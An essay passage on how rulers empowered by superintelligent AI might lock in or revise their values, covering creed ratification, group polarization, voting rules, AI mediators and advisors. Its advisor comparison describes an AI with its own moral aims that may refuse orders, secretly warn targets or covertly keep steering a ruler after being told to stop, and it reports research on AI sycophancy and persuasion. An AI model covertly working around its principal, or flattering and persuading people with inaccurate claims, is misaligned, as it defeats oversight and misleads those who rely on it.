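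Rich people already often give money away without giving up control of it. The original Giving Pledge signers have given about $206 billion, and around 80% of it went to private foundations. Collins and colleagues object that such foundations let families keep control of the donated money.

Abundance gives a ruler less reason to deny some freedoms. If machines do all the work, he has no use for forced labour, and he can let people move away if there is plenty of room. Free speech takes hardly any resources even without abundance, and criticism can't bring him down if his power is secure, but he may still hate hearing it. He may also object to how his subjects worship, whom they marry and what they teach their children. If he cares about these things for their own sake, more wealth only gives him better means of interfering.

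One of Davidson's readers argues that, beyond physical needs, most of what people want involves other people, such as being loved unconditionally or feared by everyone. A ruler can't get either by giving money away, and he may need his subjects close by and obedient. Another reader replies that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than humans, which would give the ruler less reason to dominate his subjects but also less reason to keep them alive.

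## Rulers who choose how they reflect

Suppose a ruler belongs to a small church and believes God gave him power so that every world humans settle would live by that church's creed. He is kind in most other ways, and has cured diseases and made his subjects rich. He now wants to find out whether his values are right. Nobody else can decide how he should do this, so he has to choose an idealization procedure himself while he still believes the creed.

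A ruler ratifies his creed when he chooses a procedure for reflection because it will lead him to keep the creed, or when he steers the procedure along the way so that it does. Still believing the creed at the end doesn't prove that he ratified it, because he could also have kept it after an examination that might have changed his mind. To tell the difference, one has to know what would have happened if the arguments had gone against the creed.

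### How to keep a creed

The easiest way is not to reflect at all, which means choosing the procedure for which *P*(*v*) = *v*. Forethought suspects that most people today would find open-ended reflection on what is good confusing or senseless, expect their views to survive it, or see the person they would become as alien and unwelcome. The church ruler could easily have all three attitudes. He thinks scripture has already answered the question, he expects a million years of study to confirm that answer, and if the AI told him that his reflective self would be an atheist, he would pity that self.

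Forethought also observes, without citing a survey, that people rarely act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more. It sees no reason why superintelligent advice alone would change this. People today may behave this way partly because their jobs leave them little time for philosophy, but the church ruler's reasons for not reflecting have nothing to do with time.

If he does reflect, he can order the AI to treat the creed as fixed. Forethought thinks people might protect environmentalism, a religion or an overriding concern for biological humans in this way. Fixing the creed also affects his other values. Suppose he believes that every child must learn the creed and that parents may raise their children as they see fit. The AI then tells him that some parents will never teach it. Since he can't give up the creed or change that fact, he gives up the rights of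 parents. Each later conflict ends the same way, and he could end up harsher than if he had never reflected.

The writer C. S. Lewis described something similar in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He thought new ideologies take one piece of traditional morality out of context and give it more and more weight until it overrides the rest.

The ruler could also choose an advisor who shares his creed. Past rulers had to choose their advisors from existing people, who had loyalties of their own. This ruler can order an AI trained on his church's theologians, and Forethought expects people to have a choice of AI advisors with different training and personalities. An advisor trained this way might never flatter him or hide anything, but if he asked whether the creed was true, it would honestly tell him that it was.

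A ruler who could preview the results of reflection would have even more control. He could have the AI simulate a billion ways of reflecting and then adopt one that suited him. If only one in a million left his creed intact, he would still have about a thousand to choose from, and some of them would probably look respectable.

A ruler is sometimes right to judge a procedure by its result. If the AI reported that a certain course of study would leave him wanting to torture children, he should refuse to take it. But he can use the same freedom to reject a procedure because it would make him more tolerant. It would help to ask whether he can point to a fault in the procedure, such as a false premise or a drug that dulls sympathy, and whether he would still call it a fault if the procedure had favoured the creed.

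He can get the same effect with a single procedure by stopping as soon as a session of reflection ends in the creed's favour. If each session independently has a 20% chance of ending that way, he has an 89% chance of getting the answer he wants within ten sessions. Medical researchers can fool themselves in the same way if they keep checking their data and end the trial as soon as the treatment looks good. The ruler would have to wait longer if the same strong objection came up every time, but he has centuries in which to keep trying.

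Finally, a ruler could directly alter his own mind. For example, he might ask the AI to remove the dread he feels whenever he wonders whether God exists. He may only want to sleep better, but if the dread was what kept bringing him back to the question, he may never consider it again. Forethought also describes "epistemic black holes", ideas that people are likely to adopt merely by considering them and that then discourage any further change. A ruler could adopt one by accident, even during open-ended reflection. These changes are harder to reverse than the choice of a friendly advisor, because a ruler who can no longer doubt has no reason to undo them.

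### When the creed chooses the procedure

A ruler acts in bad faith if he suspects that the creed would fail a fair test and arranges an unfair one for that reason. The optimists point out that he will remember giving the order, and that this may bother him for a long time.

A sincere ruler has no such memory to bother him. Suppose his church teaches that pride clouds the mind and prayer clears it, so he plans a century of prayer before he listens to any arguments against the creed. He would make the same plan even if he were certain that the creed would survive those arguments, so he isn't trying to protect it from them. A nationalist could just as sincerely believe that only people who love his nation can understand its worth, and so pay little attention to foreign critics.

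Lewis defended a view of this kind about morality as a whole. He thought the world's civilisations broadly share a moral tradition, which he called the *Tao*, and that only people who live by it can see how to improve it. He compared them to a great poet who changes his language out of love for it, rather than a theorist who wants to reform its spelling for commercial convenience. His view has some merit, because a person who has never cared about anyone is a poor judge of what friends owe each other. But the ruler's church, like every rival church, can claim the same authority for its own small tradition.

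Secular people also choose a procedure based on their values. Someone who believes in impartial concern will trust a procedure in which he lives through other people's suffering, and will think a century of prayer is a bad way to start. Since no procedure is privileged over all the others, everyone has to start with the standards they already have. Sincere ratification therefore feels like good judgement to the people doing it, which makes it hard for them to detect.

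Rulers could reflect carefully and still reach unreasonable views. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone who begins with the considered judgement that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He could be calm and confident, have nothing to gain, and apply Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium perfectly, yet end up with a view that was coherent but unreasonable.

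A defender of the method could allow only starting judgements that are reasonable to hold. That would exclude the random killer, but then the choice of starting judgements largely determines whether the resulting values are good, and the method doesn't explain what makes those judgements reasonable. Even if an AI truthfully reported that the ruler's values were in perfect reflective equilibrium, his subjects would learn very little about whether those values were good.

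Critics have called reflective equilibrium a high-minded form of navel-gazing, and *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) replies that they misunderstand the method. Baumberger and Brun require more than coherence. On their account, a position must also be stable between a "conservative" pull from a person's initial commitments and a "progressive" pull from the goals of inquiry, and enough of the resulting commitments must have some credibility apart from how well they fit together.

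This would rule out a creed whose only merit was that it fitted the ruler's other beliefs. But he would probably claim independent support for it, such as the peace he feels when he prays or his own unlikely rise to power. An outsider might think neither is evidence for the creed, but the ruler decides what counts as evidence.

### People who can remake values

Lewis also worried about people who could design the values of everyone born after them. He argued that humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, and that complete control of human nature would mean a few hundred people, whom he called the Conditioners, ruling billions. Earlier teachers had passed on a morality that bound them as well as their pupils. The Conditioners could produce any conscience they liked, so they would have to decide which one.

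Lewis thought the Conditioners would have no standard left to guide their choices. They couldn't ask what duty required, because they also had to decide whether anyone should go on feeling a sense of duty. The same would be true of any other value they consulted. Only motives that had never depended on a justification would survive, so the Conditioners would do whatever they felt like doing, and that would depend on heredity, digestion and the weather.

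Lewis didn't assume that the Conditioners would be bad people, and he allowed that some of their impulses might be kind. But he doubted that history contains one example of a man who stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it benevolently.

Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that, if there is an objective morality, people who stop believing in it could lose sight of something very important while they control the future. But he points out that Lewis gives almost no advice for a world without one. Lewis's argument that rule without belief in objective value is tyranny might make us hope that objective value exists, but it is not evidence that it does. Carlsmith also thinks Lewis overlooks people who regard their values as part of nature and still care about them.

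The church ruler could edit his faith out of his brain, but he would probably keep it even if he knew where it came from, because he would decide based on that faith. Similarly, a mother might learn exactly which hormones made her love her baby, and a doctor might offer to switch the love off. She would refuse because she loves the baby.

Lewis's prediction therefore fits a ruler who no longer trusts any of his values. A ruler who still trusts his values can use them to decide, but he is then using his present values to judge whether to keep them, which is close to ratification.

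There is some room between these two extremes, because a person can use some of his values to judge others. Lewis thought that a legitimate reformer shows that one moral rule conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental. If the ruler's church also teaches that God is merciful, he may come to see that a merciful God would not want him to force the creed on frightened people. He could change a great deal this way without relying on anything outside his religion. But he would need other commitments strong enough to compete with the mission, and he may have none left if he has spent two centuries settling every conflict in its favour.

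### Opening up before closing off

The optimist replies that people seldom take steps to prevent themselves from changing their minds, and that a secure ruler who did so would give up some freedom and get little in return. The optimist also doubts that many people would keep odd or incoherent preferences for centuries, and expects boredom or curiosity to change most people's minds eventually.

This seems right for ordinary preferences, but people do sometimes bind themselves for the sake of things they hold sacred, as monks do when they take lifelong vows. If the ruler thinks that billions of souls depend on him, he would see losing his faith as one of the worst things that could happen, and he might take great care to prevent it.

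The ruler who might ask for reflection on any given day has many chances to do so, but they help only if nothing rules out revising the creed first. Suppose he has a 1% chance each year of opening the creed to revision. This rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such rates. If nothing could rule out revision, the chance that he would allow it within 500 years would be 99.3%.

If there is also a 3% chance each year that he does something that closes the question for good, the probability that he opens up first is only 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. He has an even chance of doing one or the other within 17 years and a 98% chance within a century, so the last four centuries hardly affect the result.

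| Yearly chance of opening up | Yearly chance of closure | Chance that opening up comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 25% |
| 6% | 3% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3% |

The rates would probably change over time. A new ruler has to make many large decisions early, so closure may be most likely when he has reflected least. Suppose the yearly chance of closure is 10% for the first 20 years and 0.1% after that, while the yearly chance of opening up stays at 1%. He then opens up before closure only about 17% of the time. If he put off the large decisions, and with them the 20 high-risk years, for a century, and the yearly risk of closure were 0.1% in the meantime, the figure would rise to about 66%, because he would have another century in which he could open up.

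After opening up, he must also finish reflecting before closure. If he needs 50 years to think things through and accept the results, and closure remains 3% likely each year, he has a 22% chance of finishing. Multiplied by the 25% chance of starting in time, this gives an overall chance of about 5%. That is probably too pessimistic, since a man who has begun to doubt his mission is less likely to make it permanent. If his yearly chance of closure fell to 0.3% once he opened up, the overall chance would be about 22%.

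A ruler might be more likely to open up to other views if, for example, the creed predicted an event that didn't happen, or the ruler came to love someone who rejected it. Comfort could make this less likely. One reader of the 2026 debate argued that unhappy people often try to distract themselves and turn to the hard work of self-improvement only when this fails. An AI could supply distractions that never failed. The same reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and whose brain doesn't mature unless he requests it. Nobody would expect that child to grow into the best version of himself, and an adult in the same position might not do much better.

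The chance of closure depends heavily on what the ruler builds. Suppose he launches probes at 99% of the speed of light to carry the creed to other stars, and loses his faith a century later. A radio message telling them to stop would catch up with them about 9,900 light years away, after they had reached every closer world on their route. It would stop them from going further only if he had designed them to obey it, and if he had been afraid of losing his faith, he would have designed them to ignore it.

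He might also appoint successors, even though he doesn't age. Distant worlds may need governors, and he could fill the posts with copies of himself who are as devout as he was when he made them. If he gave them power to refuse his orders, he could no longer reopen the question alone.

Designing minds could close it even more firmly. The ruler could create a trillion digital people who sincerely love the creed. On Lewis's view, they would be slaves because someone else chose their values. Carlsmith disagrees, and compares two cases. In the first, someone creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. In the second, someone breaks into the house of Alice, who cares only about paperclips, and alters her brain so that she loves joy instead. Bob is as free as anyone else, even though somebody chose to create a person with his values. Altering Alice is much more like tyranny, because she already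 has values and doesn't want anyone to change them.

If Carlsmith is right, a ruler who created a trillion believers and then lost his faith would have a moral reason to leave them as they were. He could argue with them, but rewriting them would be doing to them what the intruder did to Alice. So even a ruler who became much wiser might have to accept a future he no longer thought best.

### Looking for a fair rule

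A rule for choosing procedures should select one that considers the ruler's creed fairly but could still lead the ruler to reject it. It is hard to find such a rule that doesn't rely on contested values. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so people have to appeal to human judgement at some point. Rules for choosing procedures have the same problem. For example, to apply the rule "use the procedure that corrects the most errors", someone has to decide whether believing in God is an error.

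The ruler could take some of the judgements from other people. *Reflective Equilibrium*, a paper on whether the method should be individual or public, proposes public opinion as a source of judgements about particular cases, because philosophers' judgements are more likely to be tainted by principles they already hold. The ruler could ask his subjects whether it is wrong to take a child from unbelieving parents, and then require the creed to fit their answers. This would work best soon after he took power. Once his church had run every school for two hundred years, the public would mostly repeat the creed. He could use old opinion polls instead, but he would inherit the prejudices of the respondents.

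Another rule would require the ruler to choose the procedure and the stopping date before seeing any results. This would prevent him from previewing a billion outcomes and picking one, or from stopping after a session that happened to go his way. It would not prevent him from sincerely choosing a procedure that is likely to confirm what he already believes, such as a century of prayer.

The ruler could also ask whether he would want a rival believer to follow the same rule. If everyone began with a century of prayer under their own clergy, believers in nearly every church would probably conclude that their own creed was true. The ruler might answer that his creed is the true one, but his rival would say the same. This should persuade him that the rule is a poor way to find the truth, though he has no reason to object to it if he cares only about spreading his creed.

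Carlsmith, discussing Lewis, raises a further difficulty for anti-realists. If there are no moral truths to discover together, it is hard to say how moral argument differs from manipulation. The safest approach is to help a person see what follows from the values he already has. But if the ruler really does care most about the mission, this approach would help him pursue it. Carlsmith's partial answer is that friends, art and arguments keep shaping people throughout their lives, so there may be no settled fact about what the ruler values most deeply. An advisor could then influence him without overriding any settled values, but it would have to choose the direction of that influence.

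Whether a fair rule is possible depends on what the creed teaches about its critics. If it teaches that any way of thinking that leads people to abandon it must be corrupt, the ruler will trust only procedures that endorse the creed, so any rule he accepts will ratify it. Many religious and political commitments are not like this. A believer might agree in advance to give up the mission if scholars proved that the founder forged the scriptures, or if he became convinced that a merciful God would forbid coercion. A ruler who can name such a finding can choose a procedure capable of producing it. If he can't name one, his own commitments require him to refuse any procedure that might change his mind, and nobody else has the power to make him accept one.

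## Reflection within a small group

While the church ruler governed alone, nobody could make him accept a fair test of his creed. If he shares power equally with four others, they may be able to make him accept one. But they might believe the same creed, or agree not to test it in return for his support on something they care about more. Each member can still examine his own values in private with an AI advisor. The five also need a way to decide what to do together, and talking it over will change what each of them thinks.

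### How members could correct one another

People often notice other people's excuses more easily than their own. If the nationalist proposed to begin reflecting with a century of patriotic parades, the church ruler would object at once, and the nationalist could reply that a century of prayer has the same fault. An AI could point this out too, but the church ruler could order it to drop the subject, which he couldn't do to the nationalist.

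Members may also know different things. Suppose all five know the same four arguments for launching the probes now, and each also knows one argument against it that the others have never heard. Each member alone has four arguments for and one against, but if they share everything, they have four for and five against. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because nobody can see the best choice until the members combine what they know.

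Groups are not very good at pooling what their members know, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three a hidden-profile task, in which members had to share information only some of them held to identify the best of three job candidates. When the groups talked without help, all three members chose the best candidate in only 15 of 46 groups.

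Bargaining can also limit the harm that one cruel member does. The optimist in the 2026 debate thinks roughly averaging a few people's desires would remove most of the risk from a horrible ruler, provided none of them could gain by fighting the others for power. But the outcome of a bargain depends on how strongly each person feels. Suppose the five own equal shares of the galaxy, and one would give up a tenth of his share to have his old enemies tormented. If each of the other four would give up 3% of a share to prevent it, together they can offer him 12%, and he will accept. If each would give up only 1%, they can offer him only 4%, and he will refuse. He may also learn that he can gain by threatening to be cruel.

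Voting on everything would be safer than dividing the galaxy among the five members and letting each do as he likes with his own part. If each member independently had a 5% chance of being cruel, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was cruel, and under division he would control his part of the galaxy. There would be only about a 0.1% chance that cruel members formed a majority and could win votes.

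### How members could reinforce one another

Now suppose the five all know the same argument against launching the probes, and each knows four arguments for launching them that the others have never heard. After a discussion, each member knows twenty arguments for and one against, so they all become more confident in launching, even though nobody lied or reasoned badly.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives this as one of two explanations for *group polarization* in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). Group polarization is the tendency of people who discuss a question to end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. The other explanation is social pressure, since people take their companions' opinions as evidence and want their companions to think well of them.

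Researchers first noticed that groups sometimes took bigger risks after talking. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni tested whether discussion strengthens attitudes in general. Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization* describes how they had about 140 male secondary school students discuss General de Gaulle and Americans, and measured their attitudes before and after. Students who began with a good opinion of de Gaulle came to admire him more. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* reports that later researchers found similar shifts in more than a dozen countries. For example, moderately feminist women became more strongly feminist after talking to one another.

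Solomon Asch's experiments, which Sunstein also discusses, show how strong social pressure can be. Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as another line. Without pressure, they made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but when everyone else in the room confidently gave the same wrong answer, they made mistakes 36.8% of the time. A ruler who wonders whether the creed is true can't check it as easily as the length of a line, so he may rely even more on what the others think.

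Most of these experiments used students or strangers who talked briefly. The five rulers might talk to one another for centuries, and they probably chose each other for loyalty when they took power. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* argues that extreme shifts are more likely when like-minded people meet regularly, seldom hear competing views, and share a strong identity. Sunstein (2019) points out in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* that members who dislike the group's direction may also leave. If five members rate their devotion to the mission at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, the average is 7. If the two least devoted members leave, the average rises to 8 without anyone changing their mind.

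Polarization doesn't always make values worse. A group that leaned towards mercy would probably become more merciful, and one that leaned towards doubt might become more willing to reflect. Groups can also avoid polarizing. Sunstein notes that the political scientist James Fishkin brings together people with varied views, gives them material on each side of an issue, and finds that they don't systematically polarize. The five could ask an AI for such material, but they would also need members willing to take the other side seriously.

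### Voting on whether to reflect

Whether a small group begins open-ended reflection can depend on its voting rule. Suppose a group has five members, and each independently votes to begin with probability 0.8. If all five must agree, the proposal passes with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. If three votes are enough, it passes with probability 94%.

The members probably won't vote independently, because they have similar backgrounds and listen to one another. In a simple model, all five adopt the same opinion with probability *c*, and otherwise each decides independently. The correlation between any two members' votes is then *c*. The table gives the chance that the proposal passes for a group whose members mostly favour reflection and for one whose members mostly don't.

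| Each member's chance of accepting | Votes needed | Independent votes | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | One | 99.97% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | Three | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| 80% | Five | 33% | 56% | 80% |
| 30% | One | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| 30% | Three | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| 30% | Five | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |

The more alike the members are, the less it matters how many votes a proposal needs. If all five always vote the same way, the result is the same as if one person decided. Similar views make a lone objector or a lone supporter less likely, so a proposal that needs all five votes is more likely to pass and one that needs a single vote is less likely to.

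The group could vote again after a proposal fails. But if the proposal needs all five votes and the church ruler will always refuse, further votes won't help.

A veto can also prevent lock-in. Suppose each of the five members independently has a 50% chance of wanting to launch probes that nobody can recall. The chance of a launch is 97% if any member may act alone, but 3% if all five must agree. The rules most favourable to reflection would therefore let any one member reopen a question and require all five to approve anything irreversible. However, the group would first have to adopt those rules, and the church ruler would correctly see them as a threat to his mission.

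### When the group contradicts itself

A group can hold contradictory views even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three of the rulers form a committee on digital minds. They agree that they must protect digital minds if such minds can suffer and if rulers must protect whoever can suffer, but not otherwise. They vote as follows:

| | Can digital minds suffer? | Must we protect whoever can suffer? | Must we protect digital minds? |
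|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruler B | Yes | No | No |
| Ruler C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities in a group can accept each of the premises of an argument and still reject the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002) call this the *discursive dilemma* in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In one of their examples, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether he is therefore liable. In another, three employees all vote against giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, although a majority accepts each of the three reasons for buying it.

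If the committee votes only on the two premises and accepts whatever follows, it protects digital minds, but if it votes only on the conclusion, it doesn't. If B knows that the committee will vote on the premises, he can get the result he wants by pretending to believe that digital minds can't suffer.

Changing the voting rule would not solve this problem. List and Pettit prove that, for questions connected in this way, no rule can work for whatever consistent opinions each member holds, count all members equally, treat every question alike and always return a complete and consistent set of answers. Letting A decide everything would give consistent answers but ignore B and C. Requiring all three to agree would leave every question in the table unanswered.

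An AI ordered to make the group's values coherent would therefore have to overrule a majority on some issue. The order doesn't specify which issue, and whoever chooses it can decide whether digital minds get protection. The same problem can develop slowly. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A group that ruled for centuries would face many such conflicts. If it always treated its older votes as settled, its earliest and least considered decisions would restrict all later ones.

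### AI mediators

AI systems can already help small groups agree. The best-known example is the *Habermas machine*, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member writes down an opinion. A language model then drafts a set of statements, perhaps 32, that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to hold a simulated election. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

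The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants in groups of up to five. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups that used the machine but not in groups that talked without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, which might help a lone dissenter in a small group.

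But the machine is designed to find a statement that the members will endorse, and its designers deliberately left out any assessment of whether the members' opinions were sound. If all five rulers liked the creed, the machine would probably state it very well. The members also never talk to one another directly, so they lose some of the chance to build trust or sympathy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's 2025 objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus.

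More recent experiments put an AI into live conversations. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely without it. Participants still preferred to have the AI, often because they felt it included everyone, although it didn't make them speak more equally. It also changed some decisions. Under one version of the AI, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without an AI. The researchers think this was partly because the AI kept repeating unusual proposals, which made them seem more legitimate. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that five rulers could trust a mediator that was steering them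 all in the same direction.

Córdova and colleagues obtained a better result with their hiring task. Their AI, which wasn't told which candidate was best, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. With the AI, all three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups, up from 32.6%. Some of that gain may have come from agreement alone, since groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously. But when the AI addressed the whole group, members also revealed more of what only they knew about the best candidate. A mediator like this could help the rulers find out how their policies affect people. Success is harder to define when they disagree about values, because the right answers aren't known.

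### The Soviet leadership after Stalin

The men who took over the Soviet Union when Stalin died in March 1953 had served him for years, and several had signed lists of people to be shot. Within about a month they announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners, and admitted that the police had invented a plot by Kremlin doctors. In July the Korean War, which Stalin had prolonged, ended in a truce. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the party congress, despite resistance from colleagues such as Vyacheslav Molotov.

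Stalin's successors changed course so quickly after his death that some of them had probably had doubts while he was alive but been too frightened to say so. A ruling group could likewise look unanimous for centuries because each member thought he was the only doubter. An anonymous vote might reveal their doubts, if the members trusted the AI to keep their votes secret.

Fear also helped produce the reforms. Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, proposed the amnesty and several other changes, partly to win support. His colleagues were afraid he would become the next Stalin, so they arrested him in June 1953 and had him shot that December. Every leader had a selfish reason to want a system in which losing an argument would not get him killed. Five rulers whose AI systems protected them from one another would not have that reason.

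The leaders also kept their most basic commitments. Khrushchev condemned the murder of loyal communists, but he defended the party's monopoly on power and the forced collectivisation of farms, which had led to millions of deaths. In October 1956 the leadership decided to withdraw its troops from Hungary, but the next day it decided to crush the uprising there.

In June 1957 a majority of the Soviet Communist Party's Presidium, its top decision-making body, voted to remove Khrushchev. He survived by insisting that the much larger Central Committee decide, and it took his side. The members of a small ruling group would have no larger body to appeal to, so a majority that wanted to stop reflecting could remove whoever wanted to continue.

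## What AI advisors would change

Stalin's colleagues kept their doubts to themselves because he could have them shot. An AI advisor has no family to protect and no career to lose, so it could tell a ruler what his colleagues would not. Whether it would speak up depends on how its developers built it and what the ruler tells it to do.

Suppose thousands of people are protesting in a port city. The nationalist ruler assumes the minority he dislikes is behind it and asks his AI how to end the protests.

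An *obedient advisor* answers a ruler's questions in the manner he tells it to. If he asks how to end protests, it recommends the quickest way, which is to arrest thirty organisers overnight, and supplies their names. It doesn't mention that the protests began when censors stopped a newspaper from reporting that polluted water had made children ill, because he didn't ask why they began. If he had, it would have told him the truth, so a curious ruler could learn a great deal from it.

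A *candid advisor* volunteers unwelcome facts and arguments. It tells him about the water without being asked, says that cleaning it up would end most of the protests within a month, and makes the best case it can for leaving the newspaper alone. If he still wants the names, it supplies them.

An advisor with moral aims of its own might refuse to supply them or warn the organisers. A ruler with an advisor like this has less power than the ruling groups discussed so far, whose AI systems obey them.

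| What the ruler does | Obedient advisor | Candid advisor | Advisor with moral aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blames the minority | Corrects him if he asks | Corrects him at once | Corrects him if it thinks this will help |
| Orders the arrests | Helps | Objects, then helps | May refuse |
| Tells it to stop arguing | Has nothing to change | Becomes an obedient advisor | May look for a subtler way to change his mind |

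A candid advisor therefore stays candid only as long as the ruler puts up with it.

### What better advice could fix

The optimist in the 2026 debate thinks that bad information and incompetence caused many of the deaths under past dictators, and possibly a large majority. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised Khrushchev that he would triple its meat production. He did it by slaughtering so many animals that production then collapsed. Any of the three advisors could have prevented this by counting the cattle, but only if somebody had wanted an accurate count.

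An advisor that remembered everything the ruler had said could also find contradictions he had missed. For example, he may have told his daughter that nobody should go to prison for a joke, while his courts were jailing people for jokes about him. A human aide might not dare to mention this. As with the village fines, though, the ruler could resolve the contradiction either way.

### What it could not fix

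He might also learn about the sick children and not care. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering was a big deal.

Some advice might also be too complex for him to follow. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants as a superintelligent AI might serve us. In one story, the humans may only give the ants information. They explain where the food and the predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless against a fungus. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that the ants recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal. In a third, a council of humans works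 out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, and decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

A ruler would face similar choices. If his AI may only answer questions, he will never benefit from solutions he can't understand. If he tells it to do whatever he would want if he understood, it will have to rely mostly on its own judgement. Conitzer allows that the gap between humans and AI could be much smaller, so that a talented person could just about follow the AI on one topic after a lifetime of study. A ruler who never aged could then keep up on many topics. But Conitzer doubts the gap will be that small, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work on it.

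The ruler could test his advisor on questions with answers he can check, such as when the protests will end. If it is always right, he has good reason to trust it about facts. He can't test its moral advice this way. Suppose it tells him to leave the newspaper alone for reasons that he would need four hundred years to follow. If he agrees, he is trusting the advisor, and his own values may not have changed.

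### Flattery that nobody ordered

The optimist expects a superintelligence to flatter a ruler only if the ruler asks it to. He accepts that current AI systems flatter people a great deal because of how companies train them. But he thinks an AI must be very good at telling truth from fantasy to devise new strategies and inventions, so one that flattered people without knowing it would be a weak superintelligence.

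This shows at most that a superintelligence would know when it was flattering someone, and it could still do so knowingly.

An AI can also learn to flatter without anyone ordering it to. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) explains that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

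A ruler could train his own advisor in this way without noticing. He might tell it to be honest, but cut the conversation short whenever it criticised him. If it learned from his reactions, it would criticise him less and less, even though he had never ordered it to. OpenAI corrected its mistake quickly, but ChatGPT has a huge number of users, and many complained. A ruler's advisor might have only five users, all happy with it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised people more control over how ChatGPT behaves, but a ruler could use such control to get praise as easily as blunt advice.

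The best evidence on how such flattery affects people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of people's conduct. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

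Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that didn't flatter. Those who used the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, people read a single reply about an imaginary quarrel. Flattery made them feel 62% more in the right and 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment, and 43% more in the right and 21% less willing in the other. People trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. Flattery also had a stronger effect on people who thought their advisor was objective, though only one experiment measured this.

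A possible explanation in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A ruler with a flattering advisor might hear very little about what the protesters wanted.

These experiments measured what people said they would do after one exchange, so they don't show how years of flattery would affect people. The models, which included GPT-4o, had all come out by October 2025, so the results can't show whether newer ones flatter people less.

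The optimist's claim is most convincing when the flattery requires a false statement. If the ruler falsely says that the minority poisoned the water, a truthful AI has to tell him that he is wrong. But much flattery is approval of the person. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks he did something wrong and is told, "You did what's right for you." An AI strongly committed to factual accuracy could still say that.

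### How far AI can change people's minds

A candid advisor might also argue the ruler out of his views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies found chatbots could persuade people to reject conspiracy theories or adopt them. Their own experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations.

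In most of these experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and then rated it again. Talking to an AI moved them about 14 points further than a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI.

The AI seems to have won mainly by producing more material. It wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far people's views moved, more so than the number of *accurate* claims did. People could hardly tell when the claims were false.

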